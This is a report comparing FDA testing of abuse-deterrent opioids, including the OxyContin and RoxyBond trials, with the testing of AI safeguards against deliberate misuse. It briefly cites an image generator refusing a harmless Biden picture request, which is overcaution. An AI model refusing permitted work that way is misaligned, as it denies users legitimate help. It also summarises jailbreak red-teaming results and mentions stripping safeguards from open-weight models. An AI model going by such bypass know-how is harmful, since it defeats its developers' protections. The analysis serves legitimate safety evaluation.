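# Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Testing as a Precedent for Testing AI Safeguards Against Deliberate Misuse

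## What abuse-deterrent opioids are and why they were tested

Abuse-deterrent opioids are prescription painkillers in tablets or capsules designed to be harder or less rewarding to crush, snort or inject. The best known is the version of OxyContin that Purdue Pharma put on the US market in August 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since built a system for testing how well such products resist people who want to defeat them, and researchers have studied how users behaved after the products went on sale. Developers of artificial intelligence now have a similar problem. They sell something useful, but a minority of users want to do harm with it, and the safeguards have to withstand repeated attempts to get around them.

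### Why users crushed OxyContin

Opioids, which include morphine, oxycodone, heroin and fentanyl, are drugs that act on the same receptors in the brain and spinal cord. They relieve pain. They also produce euphoria, which is why some people take them without being in pain, and they slow breathing, which is how an overdose kills. A dose that reaches the brain within minutes gives a stronger high and is more dangerous than the same dose spread over an afternoon.

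An ordinary oxycodone tablet works for four to six hours, so a patient with constant pain has to keep taking them day and night. Extended-release tablets release the drug slowly and are taken every twelve hours, so each one must contain as much drug as two or three ordinary tablets. OxyContin, which the FDA approved in December 1995, was the first extended-release oxycodone product. Its safety depended on the slow-release mechanism staying intact, because anyone who broke the mechanism got the twelve-hour supply at once.

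According to FDA's timeline of the opioid crisis, its reviewers thought slow absorption would make OxyContin less attractive to abuse by denying users an immediate "rush". They also relied on the record of MS Contin, a slow-release morphine that doctors had used since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. The reviewers knew that tablets could be crushed, since the 1995 label warned that injecting a crushed tablet could kill, but they had no evidence that crushing and then swallowing or snorting would become widespread. That practice became widespread, and the number of Americans who said they had taken OxyContin for non-medical purposes rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 1.9 million in 2002 and 2.8 million in 2003.

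The 1995 reasoning was sound for patients who swallowed the tablet whole, but it assumed that patients would do so. It also relied on the small number of reported problems with MS Contin, which turned out to be poor evidence about a different product with different buyers.

### What FDA means by abuse and by deterrence

FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), its guidance to companies on testing these products, distinguishes abuse from misuse, though people often use the words interchangeably. Abuse is intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, for a desirable psychological or physiological effect, such as taking a single tablet at a party to get high. Misuse is intentional therapeutic use of a drug in an inappropriate way, as when a patient doubles the dose because the pain is bad.

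The guidance defines abuse-deterrent properties as those "shown to meaningfully deter abuse", even if they do not fully prevent it. FDA asks for four kinds of evidence: laboratory attempts to defeat the product (Category 1), drug levels in the blood of people who take it (Category 2), experienced users' ratings of how much they like it (Category 3) and, once it is on sale, data on actual abuse (Category 4). This evidence nearly always compares the product with another one, the comparator, which should be harder to abuse as better products reach the market. For the same reason, FDA declined to set a minimum size of effect.

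### How the deterrents work

By October 2018, ten opioids had labels describing abuse-deterrent properties, according to the regulatory history that FDA (2018) prepared for its outside advisers. Seven of them, including OxyContin, rely on physical and chemical barriers. The usual ingredient is a polymer, a substance made of very long chain-like molecules. In a dry tablet, the chains tangle and bind, so the tablet tends to deform under force instead of crumbling as an ordinary tablet does. In water, the chains swell into a thick gel. This gel releases the drug slowly in the patient's gut, and it also makes the drug harder to inject because it does not pass easily through a needle.

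The other three products contain an antagonist, a drug that occupies the opioid receptors and blocks the high. The difficulty is keeping it from blocking pain relief too. Embeda, a morphine capsule, contains the antagonist naltrexone, sealed so that it should be released only if someone tampers with the contents. Targiniq, an oxycodone tablet, contains the antagonist naloxone, unsealed. The body breaks down most swallowed naloxone before it can act, so it should not affect a patient who takes the tablet as prescribed. Snorted or injected naloxone escapes that breakdown and blocks the oxycodone.

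FDA's guidance lists further approaches. Aversive ingredients cause discomfort when a user tampers with the product or takes too much; the standard example is a substance that irritates the lining of the nose. Some delivery systems, such as a slow-release injection or an implant under the skin, leave no tablet to crush. A prodrug becomes the active opioid only after the body's enzymes convert it, which should make it harder to get a fast effect by snorting or injecting it. The last two categories cover combinations of these methods and novel methods.

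A plausible mechanism does not guarantee that a drug will deter abuse. The prodrug Apadaz contains hydrocodone in an inactive form, which should in theory have discouraged abuse, but tests found no deterrent effect by any of the routes examined (swallowing, snorting, smoking or injecting). FDA still approved Apadaz as a painkiller in February 2018, and had the failed results included on the label to inform prescribers.

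FDA acknowledges that because all these products must deliver an opioid to the patient, they will also deliver one to anyone else who takes them the same way. The designs don't stop someone from swallowing several intact tablets, which FDA in 2015 called the most common form of abuse. The agency's current public page, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics*, makes the same point but calls this "one of the most common" forms, and adds that the products are not "abuse- or addiction-proof". The National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), which FDA commissioned, is more skeptical and refers to opioids with "supposedly abuse-deterrent properties".

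Some hospice patients and people who have trouble swallowing need opioids that a carer can crush or give as a liquid. The FDA therefore wants opioids without deterrent properties to stay available in some clinical settings, which means an unprotected alternative will always exist somewhere.

### From the first refusal to the 2020 review

Purdue applied to sell a reformulated OxyContin in November 2007, and FDA rejected the application in October 2008. Rappaport (2009), who ran the FDA division responsible for painkillers, gives the reasons in *Summary Review for Regulatory Action*. The studies behind Purdue's claims were of poor quality, and the company had no adequate plan for managing the drug's risks. Purdue also meant to reformulate only the lower strengths and sell the 60 mg and 80 mg tablets in the old form under the same name, so prescribers might well have assumed that the strongest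 tablets were protected too. FDA told the company to repeat the laboratory work blind, preferably through an independent party, and to consult people with experience of extracting the drug for abuse.

Purdue returned in 2009 with better data and all strengths reformulated. FDA's advisers voted 14 to 4, with one abstention, in favour of approval. They accepted that the new tablet resisted ordinary household methods of preparing it for snorting or injection, but also that determined users would still find a way. FDA refused again that December, this time on procedural grounds, because a revised risk plan had arrived only about a week before the deadline. FDA approved the tablet in April 2010.

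Rappaport called the new tablet "an important incremental change" and insisted on a study, after launch, of whether abuse, addiction, overdose and death declined. Laboratory results showing that the new tablet was harder to crush could not establish what people who had crushed the old one would do next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1995 | FDA approves the original OxyContin |
| October 2008 | FDA refuses Purdue's first application for a reformulated version |
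| December 2009 | FDA refuses the second application |
| April 2010 | FDA approves reformulated OxyContin |
| August 2010 | Purdue stops shipping the original to pharmacies and switches to the new tablet |
| December 2011 | FDA approves a reformulated Opana ER, an extended-release oxymorphone tablet |
| April 2013 | OxyContin's label gains a description of its abuse-deterrent properties |
| April 2015 | FDA issues its final guidance on testing and labelling |
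| June and July 2017 | FDA asks Endo Pharmaceuticals to withdraw reformulated Opana ER, which some users had taken to injecting; Endo agrees |
| September 2020 | FDA's advisers review four required studies of what reformulated OxyContin achieved |

The OxyContin label change almost certainly happened in April 2013. FDA's 2018 history gives the year as 2012, but the agency's timeline records its OxyContin decisions on 16 April 2013, and the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2013) covered them the following day.

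### AI safeguards, and why the comparison holds

The AI systems discussed here are large general-purpose models that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks unaided. The same knowledge of biology that speeds up vaccine research could help someone make a weapon, a concern that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Many now combine these measures so that a user who gets past one meets another, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These safeguards target misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define as "the intentional use of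 AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This definition is closer to FDA's "abuse" than to its "misuse", because it centers on intent to do something illegitimate.

A bypass, or jailbreak, is any technique that gets harmful help out of a model despite its safeguards. Some bypasses take far more effort than others. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it examined for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. More recently, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models. Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood everything it tried, and it found no general bypass for either below an estimated cost of $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect because a skilled user can remove the safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a formal model of release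 decisions to argue that even removable safeguards can discourage opportunists. Such safeguards are worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the friction and lost benefit they impose on everyone else.

That is close to FDA's position on tablets, which is that they should deter abuse but can't be expected to prevent it, and that the deterrence has to be weighed against the burden on legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. As an example of getting it wrong, they describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refusing a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A hospice patient who cannot swallow a crush-resistant tablet faces a more serious form of the same problem. People can also still abuse these tablets by swallowing them, and AI safeguards have a similar limit. A model has to answer ordinary questions about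 chemistry or network security to be useful to chemists and engineers, and it will give the same answers to a person with bad intentions who asks in an ordinary way.

Abuse-deterrent opioids and AI safeguards are most alike in what testers need to find out. In both fields, showing that a protection works against a cooperative user proves very little. Testers need to know how much time, skill and money it takes to defeat the protection, and what people turn to when it deters them. The two are less alike in how protections are defeated and repaired. Users must defeat tablets one at a time, whereas a working bypass of an AI safeguard can spread as text. But a developer that hosts its own model can repair a safeguard overnight, while Purdue could not change tablets it had already sold.

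Writers on AI have borrowed from other fields before. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares patching jailbreaks to the cat-and-mouse game of cybersecurity, in which defenders block one attack and leave many similar ones open. The FDA is also a popular model, mostly for its power to keep a product off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe and effective. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and thinks the agency's methods carry over best to particular applications, where someone can check safety and benefit against a defined use. A general-purpose model has no defined use, and listing its possible harms in advance may be impossible. Abuse-deterrent testing is a narrower precedent because it starts from a known kind of harm and a known kind of adversary. A limited search found no published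 work that applies it to AI safeguards, so the comparison is this report's own.

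## Laboratory tests that try to defeat the tablet

Category 1 studies take place entirely in the laboratory. Chemists take the tablet the company intends to sell and try to turn it into something a person could snort, smoke, inject or swallow for a faster high. FDA expects them to know both the product's chemistry and the methods available to people who abuse opioids. They also have to test what a patient might do innocently, such as chewing a slow-release tablet or taking it with alcohol, because either could release the drug much too fast.

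Testing the version that will go on sale is important because ingredients alone do not determine how a tablet behaves. In FDA's *Public Meeting on Pre-Market Evaluation of Abuse-Deterrent Properties of Opioid Drug Products* (2016), a transcript of a discussion with drugmakers, Lucinda Buhse, the head of the agency's testing laboratories, said that of two tablets made from identical ingredients by different processes, only one deterred abuse. Her colleague Rik Lostritto added that FDA then had no procedure for ensuring that a tablet kept its deterrent properties until its expiry date.

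### Working up from simple attacks

The testers' goal depends on the product's design. With an extended-release tablet, they try to break the slow-release mechanism. An immediate-release tablet has no such mechanism, so they try to turn it into a form that can be snorted or injected. If the product contains an antagonist, they try to separate the antagonist from the opioid.

Testers usually begin by breaking the tablet up and measuring the fragments, since small particles are easier to snort and may release the drug faster. Then they measure how much opioid passes into a liquid, and how quickly. Other measurements depend on the route of abuse. For smoking, testers record how much of the drug turns to vapour. For injection, they record how much ends up in a syringe, how thick the liquid is and whether it will pass through a needle. They also have to report how much effort each method took.

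The attacks range from simple to sophisticated, and FDA lets testers stop once they have defeated the protection. If 90 percent of the opioid comes out in ten minutes, they don't need to repeat the test for thirty minutes. Resistance to a difficult method adds little protection when a simple method works, because users will choose the simple one.

Defeat is harder to define. Lostritto placed the failure point where someone has applied enough "energy, knowledge and time" to make abuse likely. He accepted that any design will fail given enough of all three, and thought that success by "heroic" measures might have no bearing on real abuse. But the three are hard to combine into one measure, since a method may take many hours but hardly any work. Mario Mendoza of Pfizer told the same meeting that how much effort people would tolerate would also depend on what else was available locally. He suggested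 that fifteen minutes spent on a tablet in New York City might not be equivalent to an hour in North Dakota.

There is also no obvious amount of drug that marks failure. Lostritto thought the percentage that counts as failure should depend on the opioid's potency. Tablet strength matters too, because half the contents of an 80 mg oxycodone tablet is more than a whole 30 mg tablet.

FDA suggests that companies may sometimes find it useful to ask people who abuse prescription opioids how they would attack the product. A chemist can work out which attacks are possible, but users know which ones other users would bother to try, how long they would wait, and how unpleasant a result they would tolerate. FDA was firmer in 2008, when it told Purdue to seek such advice.

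### Why the comparator gets stricter

A result such as "20 percent extracted" is hard to interpret without a comparison. Elisabeth Kovacs of the generic drugmaker Apotex pointed out at the 2016 meeting that some opioids barely dissolve under certain conditions. Under those conditions, such a drug would look well protected even in a tablet with no deterrent features. Running the same tests on an ordinary tablet of the same opioid shows how much of the resistance comes from the tablet's design.

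A comparison of two products can be fair even if testers treat them differently. The products may fail under slightly different conditions that take about the same work and knowledge to create, and in that case Lostritto preferred to compare the effort needed to reach the same outcome. He likened this to comparing apples and oranges by measuring the sugar in each.

The comparator also determines how good a new product has to be. When all the similar products on sale are conventional, the new one has to improve on a conventional tablet. Once a similar product's label describes deterrent properties, FDA considers that product the appropriate comparator, so the next company has to test against a stronger product.

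In FDA's *Pre-Market Evaluation of Abuse-Deterrent Properties of Opioid Drug Products Public Meeting* (2016), the transcript of the previous day's session, the senior official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency wanted "progressively better" deterrence. He said that with enough evidence that the products worked, FDA could potentially refuse new drugs with weaker deterrent properties than existing ones, and later act against weaker products already on sale.

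Comparing a new tablet with an existing abuse-deterrent product is a demanding test only if the existing product deters abuse well. The maker of IPC Oxy, a later extended-release oxycodone tablet, compared it with reformulated OxyContin. The National Center for Health Research (NCHR) objected that OxyContin was not necessarily a high standard, and asked FDA's advisers to insist on human studies as well as laboratory results. The advisers voted 22 to 1 against approval. NCHR had a similar concern about RoxyBond, which stood to become the first immediate-release opioid with a deterrent label. NCHR thought the evidence FDA accepted for RoxyBond would become the standard for later drugs.

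### From the laboratory to the bloodstream

Extraction tests show how much drug a person could get out of a tablet, but not how fast it would enter the body. Category 2, or pharmacokinetic, studies measure that speed. Testers prepare doses for volunteers using the manipulation that, based on the Category 1 results, should release the most drug. They compare the manipulated product with the intact one, and both with manipulated and intact versions of the comparator.

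Healthy people can take part in studies of swallowed opioids if they also receive naltrexone, which blocks the opioid's effects but leaves it measurable in the blood. For studies of snorting, FDA allows only people who have already abused opioids that way.

Repeated blood samples give a curve of drug concentration over time, from which researchers take several measures:

- **Peak concentration**, or Cmax, is the highest point on the curve.
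- **Time to peak**, or Tmax, is the interval between taking the dose and reaching that point.
- **Total exposure** is the area under the whole curve. If C(t) is the concentration at time t, the area is ∫C(t)dt.
- **Early exposure** is the area under the first part only, such as the first 30 minutes or two hours.

Measuring early exposure can reveal a difference that total exposure does not show. A crushed tablet and an intact one may deliver the same amount of oxycodone over a day, even though the crushed one delivers most of it in the first hour. A fast rise in blood levels matters because users feel the effect sooner and more sharply. FDA cites experiments on injection speed and on how fast blood levels rise, but says only that the rate of rise "is thought to contribute" to differences in abuse potential.

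Measuring blood levels can also correct a misleading laboratory result. Buhse described a ground-up tablet that swelled into a gel in an apparatus designed to measure drug release from intact tablets. Almost no drug seemed to come out, but it might have been trapped in the gel, and the body might have released it.

Category 2 results in turn affect the next stage of testing. If food increases absorption, FDA wants subjects in later studies of oral abuse to eat first, so that those studies test the worst case. If manipulating an extended-release product doesn't change the drug's level in the blood over time, drug-liking studies by that route may be unnecessary.

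### The rule for generic copies

A generic is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug, and pharmacists can usually substitute one for the other. FDA's *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence of Generic Solid Oral Opioid* (2017) asks the maker of a generic to show that the drug is "no less abuse deterrent" than the brand by every potential route of abuse. FDA was concerned that people who abuse opioids would seek out a generic that was easier to defeat.

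A generic has to resist abuse as well as the brand-name tablet does, even by routes that the brand's label does not mention. Otherwise it might be just as hard to snort but easier to inject, and so move users to a more dangerous route.

The copy may use a different formulation, so testers look for the most effective manipulation of each product separately, working through tiers of increasing difficulty. For a given liquid, R is the highest percentage of opioid they extract from the brand within 30 minutes, and T is the highest percentage from the copy.

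1. If R is 50 or more with any liquid in the tier, FDA considers that the brand has no deterrence at that level of effort, and the comparison ends.
2. If R is below 50 with all of them, the copy passes only if T is less than R + 10 every time.
3. A copy that passes goes on to the next tier. A copy that fails counts as less deterrent, and testing stops.

The results have to meet these limits statistically, normally with six tablets of each product and a 5 percent error rate. If testers can extract 25 percent of the drug from the brand, for example, the copy must yield less than 35 percent. Because the margin is fixed, it is proportionally looser when the brand resists extraction well. If the brand yields 5 percent, a copy could yield almost 15 percent, nearly three times as much drug, and still pass.

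FDA acknowledged that no reliable laboratory test existed for deterrence of abuse by snorting or swallowing, and recommended comparing blood levels for those routes where relevant. It generally did not ask generic makers for drug-liking studies. When the guidance came out in November 2017, FDA had not approved any generic opioid with abuse-deterrent properties.

### How RoxyBond performed

RoxyBond is an immediate-release oxycodone tablet developed by Inspirion Delivery Sciences. It is meant to release its drug quickly when swallowed, so the company sought to show that it deterred snorting and injecting. Inspirion's *RoxyBond Briefing Document* (2017), written for a meeting of FDA's advisers that April, compares RoxyBond throughout with Roxicodone, a conventional tablet of the same drug.

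Technicians tried to break down RoxyBond and Roxicodone tablets with seven household tools. They spent up to five minutes with each tool and rated the difficulty from 1, "very easy", to 10, "impossible". Roxicodone became a fine powder in seconds. Only one tool consistently reduced RoxyBond to particles small enough to snort, and treating the tablets beforehand made little difference.

The contrast was greater in the injection tests. After one minute, technicians could draw 98 percent of Roxicodone's oxycodone into a syringe through the finest needle they tried. Under the same basic conditions, intact RoxyBond tablets yielded at most 2 percent, even after half an hour. Manipulated RoxyBond tablets formed a thick material that contained little recoverable drug and was hard to draw up through even the widest needle, with a median difficulty of 9.

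Inspirion described this as testing "to failure", and some of the harsher methods did extract more. One series recovered up to 51 percent after a complicated sequence of steps, but it used volumes of liquid that would be impractical to inject. The company also recovered more drug in small volumes by using liquids that cannot be injected directly, and argued that making the result injectable would take considerable time and chemical knowledge.

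For the blood-level study, the researchers prepared RoxyBond with the one tool that had worked on it and Roxicodone with another that had easily powdered it. Of the 31 experienced users who entered the treatment phase, 29 completed it. Snorted RoxyBond produced a lower and later peak than snorted Roxicodone, and lower early exposure at every point measured over six hours. It also produced a lower peak than RoxyBond swallowed whole, so in this study snorting the tablet slowed the drug's absorption.

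The tablet still had to work for patients. When people swallowed it as intended, total exposure was within the standard range for equivalence to Roxicodone. Peak concentration narrowly missed that range, because its lower confidence limit was 79 percent and the minimum is 80. Inspirion and FDA agreed that this should not affect pain relief, since doctors adjust opioid doses to each patient.

The advisers voted 19 to 0, with one abstention, to recommend approval, according to FDAnews' *In a Joint Meeting, Advisory Committees Recommend Approval of Abuse Deterrent Opioid*. RoxyBond then became the first immediate-release opioid with abuse-deterrent language on its label, although Pink Sheet's *Opioid Abuse-Deterrence* noted that some panelists had reservations about such claims without more real-world data.

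### Publishing the results without a road map

A full account of these tests would tell readers how to defeat the tablet. Inspirion therefore used codes in its document for important details such as the tools, solvents, temperatures and needle sizes. Readers can learn that "Tool G" produced small particles, but not what Tool G was. Lostritto was deliberately vague at the 2016 meeting for the same reason, explaining that FDA did not want to give out "recipes".

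FDA also uses code letters for solvents when it reports its own findings. *Corrections to FDA In Vitro Abuse Deterrent Open Session Backgrounder* (Stevens, 2016) corrected a sentence about Troxyca, a product that FDA's advisers were reviewing. The original sentence listed four "Common Solvents" that had defeated the formulation, identified only as A, G, K and N, and the correction removed K. The public could see that the product had failed and that FDA had corrected the list, without learning which solvents to use.

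Advisers can discuss some matters in private. FDA (2017) announced that at least part of the RoxyBond meeting would be closed. The meeting began at 8 a.m., and FDA opened it to the public at 9:15.

The secrecy is only partial, since FDA's public guidance lists common household items and liquids that companies should try. The codes conceal which combinations succeeded. They also prevent an independent chemist from repeating a test that used Tool G, or telling whether another company's Tool G is the same tool. More importantly, outsiders cannot judge whether the testers overlooked an obvious attack.

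### The limits of the testers' ingenuity

A failed attack shows only that these testers did not succeed with these methods. Even when they do succeed, the least effort that worked for them is an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because someone else may find an easier way. Inspirion's technicians had seven tools and five minutes with each, whereas users have as long as they like and can copy a method once one of them finds it. Red-teamers, the people AI developers employ to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it, may also miss easier methods.

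The company that hopes to sell the tablet also runs or commissions most of the tests. Buhse warned applicants against submitting only "the data that makes the product look good", and noted that her laboratory often had to find vulnerabilities itself. A small change to a company's own procedure could be enough to reveal one. But FDA lacked the capacity to test every application this way.

Even thorough laboratory testing has to rely on assumptions about how people behave. The RoxyBond document treats the need for a wide needle as a barrier because users do not prefer wide needles, and it dismisses some extraction methods because users would have little reason to try them. Both assumptions are plausible, but the extraction tests could not confirm either.

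Standard tests would solve part of the problem. Agreed equipment and methods would make it easier to compare products and harder for a company to choose a test that favors its own. Kovacs presented data showing that different models of the same household appliance produced very different particle sizes. In 2016 Lostritto described FDA's plans for standard tests as starting from "a blank sheet of paper". But companies could design tablets to pass a fixed list of tests, and people who abuse the tablets would have no reason to stick to that list. Lostritto wanted to combine standard tests with a search for each product's failure point. That search would still depend on the testers' skill.

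## Drug-liking studies in experienced users

Category 3 studies test whether experienced users like the effects of a manipulated opioid enough to want it again. Blood levels show only how quickly the drug enters the body. Researchers give each person a manipulated dose of the new product and a manipulated dose of its comparator, and the person rates how much they like the effects of each. Laboratory staff have already done their best to defeat the tablet by then, so the study measures how much an abuser would like the drug after that effort. An equivalent study of an AI safeguard would measure how useful a model's answers were to someone who had partly got round it, which a count of successful bypasses does not show.

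### Who takes part

FDA prefers a randomized, double-blind crossover trial, in which every subject takes every treatment, on separate days and in random order. People use rating scales differently, and comparing each person's scores with one another removes much of that variation, so the trials can be small. *Association of partial systemic exposure and abuse potential for opioid analgesics* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) pooled 11 trials that companies had submitted to FDA in support of deterrent labels, each with liking scores from 25 to 46 people.

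The treatments include a placebo and a positive control, an opioid product that people are known to like, which usually also serves as the comparator. The subjects are recreational opioid users with experience of the route under study. FDA generally excludes people who are physically dependent on opioids, and people in or seeking treatment, because taking part could make them relapse. It makes an exception for products containing an antagonist, since dependent subjects can show whether the antagonist causes withdrawal.

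Before the main trial, a qualifying phase screens out people who can't tell the drug from the placebo. Each candidate takes both without knowing which is which. Under the typical rule that Zhao and colleagues describe, a candidate must rate the placebo between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale and the opioid at 65 or more, with at least 15 points between them. This makes a real difference between products easier to detect, but it also means that the results describe people who reliably enjoy the drug. The screening is imperfect. FDA reports that about 10 percent of subjects still score the placebo above 65 in the main trial, and 5 percent score it above 75.

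Keeping the subjects blind is harder than in most drug trials. They know what oxycodone feels like, and they may notice that one sample is a fine powder and another is coarse and bulky. FDA suggests opaque containers and placebos that match the samples. But the bulk of a crushed deterrent tablet may be part of what discourages people from snorting it, in which case hiding it completely would remove an effect the trial is supposed to measure.

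### The scale and the test

The main measure is a line on a screen with the words "at this moment, my liking for this drug is". The line runs from 0 on the left (strong disliking) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (strong liking). Subjects mark it repeatedly over several hours, and the highest mark is their peak liking, or Emax. After the main effects have passed, researchers also ask questions such as how much subjects liked the drug overall and whether they would take it again. FDA treats those answers as secondary. It also asks reviewers to consider how quickly liking begins and how long it lasts, though it concedes that a weaker but longer-lasting effect is difficult to interpret.

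Suppose that C is the mean peak liking for the comparator, T is the mean for the deterrent product and P is the mean for the placebo. FDA's 2015 guidance asks for two tests:

1. **Validation:** C − P must exceed a margin of at least 15 points. Otherwise the trial has not shown that its subjects liked the comparator, and it can't show that they liked something else less.
2. **Deterrence:** C − T must exceed δ∗(C − 50).

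In the deterrence test, C − 50 measures the comparator's appeal as the number of points it scores above neutral. The new product must remove a fraction δ∗ of that appeal, where δ∗ is between 0 and 1. If the comparator scores 90 and δ∗ is 0.25, the margin is 10 points. The company must set δ∗ in its protocol before the trial, but FDA did not specify a value.

Both tests use a 2.5 percent significance level, so the data have to make it unlikely that the true difference is at or below the margin. An observed difference slightly larger than the margin is not enough.

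Because a mean can hide large differences between people, FDA also asks for the percentage reduction in each subject. For someone who scores the comparator c and the deterrent product t, this is

reduction = (c − t) / (c − 50) × 100%.

Anyone who scores the comparator at 50 or less counts as having no reduction. FDA considered measuring from each person's placebo score instead of from 50, but rejected this because it gives unreliable subjects larger reductions. Under that method, if two people both score the comparator 90 and the deterrent product 70, someone who scores the placebo 50 has a 50 percent reduction, while someone who scores it 70 has a 100 percent reduction. The second person appears fully deterred only because they liked the placebo.

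The company also chooses in advance between two ways of analysing these percentages. In a responder analysis, the trial must show that more than half of the subjects are responders, meaning that their reduction is at least δ∗ (30 percent, if δ∗ is 0.3). In the other, it must show that the median reduction exceeds δ∗. A product that strongly deters a minority and leaves everyone else unaffected will fail either test.

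### What the OxyContin study found

Purdue tested snorting of the reformulated OxyContin in a trial called OTR 1018, which supported the tablet's 2013 label. Harris, Perrino and colleagues published the results in *Abuse Potential, Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, and Safety of Intranasally Administered Crushed Oxycodone HCl*. Purdue paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

The researchers recruited adults in Toronto who had snorted opioids recreationally. They excluded physically dependent users by giving each candidate naloxone, which brings on withdrawal in such people. In the qualifying phase, candidates snorted oxycodone powder on one day and lactose on another. Those who qualified gave the oxycodone a mean peak liking score of 94.3 and the lactose 45.1.

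Thirty people entered the main trial and 27 completed it. They snorted five preparations at least 48 hours apart: a placebo, the new tablet crushed finely, the new tablet crushed coarsely, the original tablet crushed finely, and plain oxycodone powder. Each active dose contained 30 mg of oxycodone. The liking scores below come from the October 2019 OxyContin label (FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*), and the other figures come from Harris and colleagues.

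| Measure | New tablet, finely crushed | Original tablet, finely crushed | Oxycodone powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean peak liking | 80.4 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| Median peak liking | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean peak overall liking, asked later | 69.7 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Mean peak willingness to take again | 64.0 | 89.6 | 86.6 |
| Mean peak value in hypothetical cash choices | $17.01 | $27.95 | $27.30 |
| Mean peak blood concentration (ng/mL) | 29.4 | 59.6 | 52.1 |
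| Median time to that peak (hours) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The new tablet was worse for the user on every measure, but by very different amounts. Its peak blood concentration was 44 percent lower than the powder's. Its "abuse quotient", the peak concentration divided by the time taken to reach it, was more than 80 percent lower. Mean peak liking fell by only 8.9 points, to 80.4, which is still high on a scale where 50 is neutral. Someone judging the tablet by its abuse quotient would have expected far more deterrence than the subjects reported.

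Users liked the new tablet even less when it was coarsely crushed. Its mean overall liking was 61.1, not significantly different from the placebo's 48.9. The tablet would therefore appeal much less to users without the patience to grind it finely. FDA judges a product on the manipulation that releases the most drug, so it would judge this tablet on the finely crushed version.

Some of the deterrence came from discomfort and mess. Granules fell from the nostrils of 10 of the 29 people who snorted the finely crushed new tablet, compared with two of 28 for the original and nobody for the powder. Nasal congestion was also more common, although most ratings of irritation were very low. Little of the drug seems to have been wasted, since total exposure to oxycodone was about the same for all the active treatments.

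### Applying the 2015 test to OxyContin

FDA published its final guidance two years after it approved the label, so Purdue never had to pass the test described above. Running the numbers anyway shows how strong the evidence was. With oxycodone powder as the comparator:

- The difference in mean peak liking is 89.3 − 80.4 = 8.9 points.
- The powder's appeal above neutral is 89.3 − 50 = 39.3 points.
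- The new tablet removed 8.9 / 39.3 of that appeal, or about 23 percent.
- With δ∗ at 0.3, the margin would be 0.3 × 39.3 = 11.8 points, which the observed difference does not reach.

The original tablet is an equally legitimate comparator and gives a better result. The difference is 13.6 points out of 44.0, or 31 percent, and the margin would be 13.2. But the difference exceeds the margin by only 0.4 points, which would not satisfy a test at the 2.5 percent level. The two means have standard errors of 3.9 and 2.7 points, so the difference between them must be uncertain by more than a point.

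The individual results explain the modest averages. Of the 27 people who took both the new tablet and the powder, 12 had no reduction in liking. The other 15 had some reduction; nine of them had a reduction of at least 30 percent, and six of those nine had at least 50 percent. With a 30 percent threshold, only a third of the 27 were responders, but the test requires convincing evidence of a majority. An exact binomial test would need 20 responders. The new tablet would also fail the median test, because the median reduction was less than 30 percent. The pattern was nearly the same when the comparison was with the original tablet, with 12 of 28 people having no reduction and ten having at least 30 percent.

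These failures depend on a threshold that FDA never set. With δ∗ at 0.1, the margin against powder would be only 3.9 points, and the tablet might well have passed. Harris and colleagues also did their responder analysis after the trial, which they had not designed around any such threshold. The scale may also have hidden some deterrence, because half or more of the subjects gave both the original tablet and the powder the maximum score of 100. A subject who also gave the new tablet 100 would count as having no reduction, even if they preferred the powder.

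The choice of question matters at least as much as the choice of δ∗. Measured from neutral, the new tablet scored 43 percent lower than the powder on overall liking and 62 percent lower on willingness to take the drug again. FDA's primary measure, liking at this moment, was the least favourable of the three to OxyContin. The later questions let people take the slow onset and the blocked nose into account, and a decision to buy the tablet again probably depends more on that overall judgement than on peak liking.

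### What the design leaves out

Subjects in a liking study receive a dose that someone else has prepared. FDA wants the deterrent product and the comparator ground to similar particle sizes, even if that takes different methods. This isolates the effect of the drug, but it also removes the main obstacle a crush-resistant tablet presents. The study therefore understates deterrence in this respect, because a person who would have given up on crushing the tablet can still record a liking score of 80.

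In other respects, OTR 1018 probably overstates deterrence. Its subjects received each preparation once, in a clinic, at a fixed dose. They could not take a second tablet, improve their technique or ask other users for advice. With practice, users may learn to keep in granules that fell out of the nose on the first attempt.

The trials also exclude dependent users, who take opioids partly to hold off withdrawal and so may not be discouraged much by a duller high. According to *Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse*, researchers rarely include people with a serious psychiatric illness, chronic pain or another substance problem, although many people who abuse opioids fit one of those descriptions. FDA has good ethical reasons for these exclusions, but they mean that the trials describe healthy recreational users, who may be the easiest people to deter.

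The subjects also don't have to choose between the new tablet and something else. OTR 1018 came closest by asking them to make hypothetical choices between another dose to take home and an envelope containing between 25 cents and $50. On average, they still valued the new tablet at about three-fifths as much as the old one. How this difference affects actual drug use depends on what else is for sale. A user who can get ordinary oxycodone at the same price has good reason to prefer it, but one who can get only the new tablet may settle for it. Some users may also switch from snorting the tablet to injecting it, as some users of reformulated Opana ER did, and a study of snorting can't detect that.

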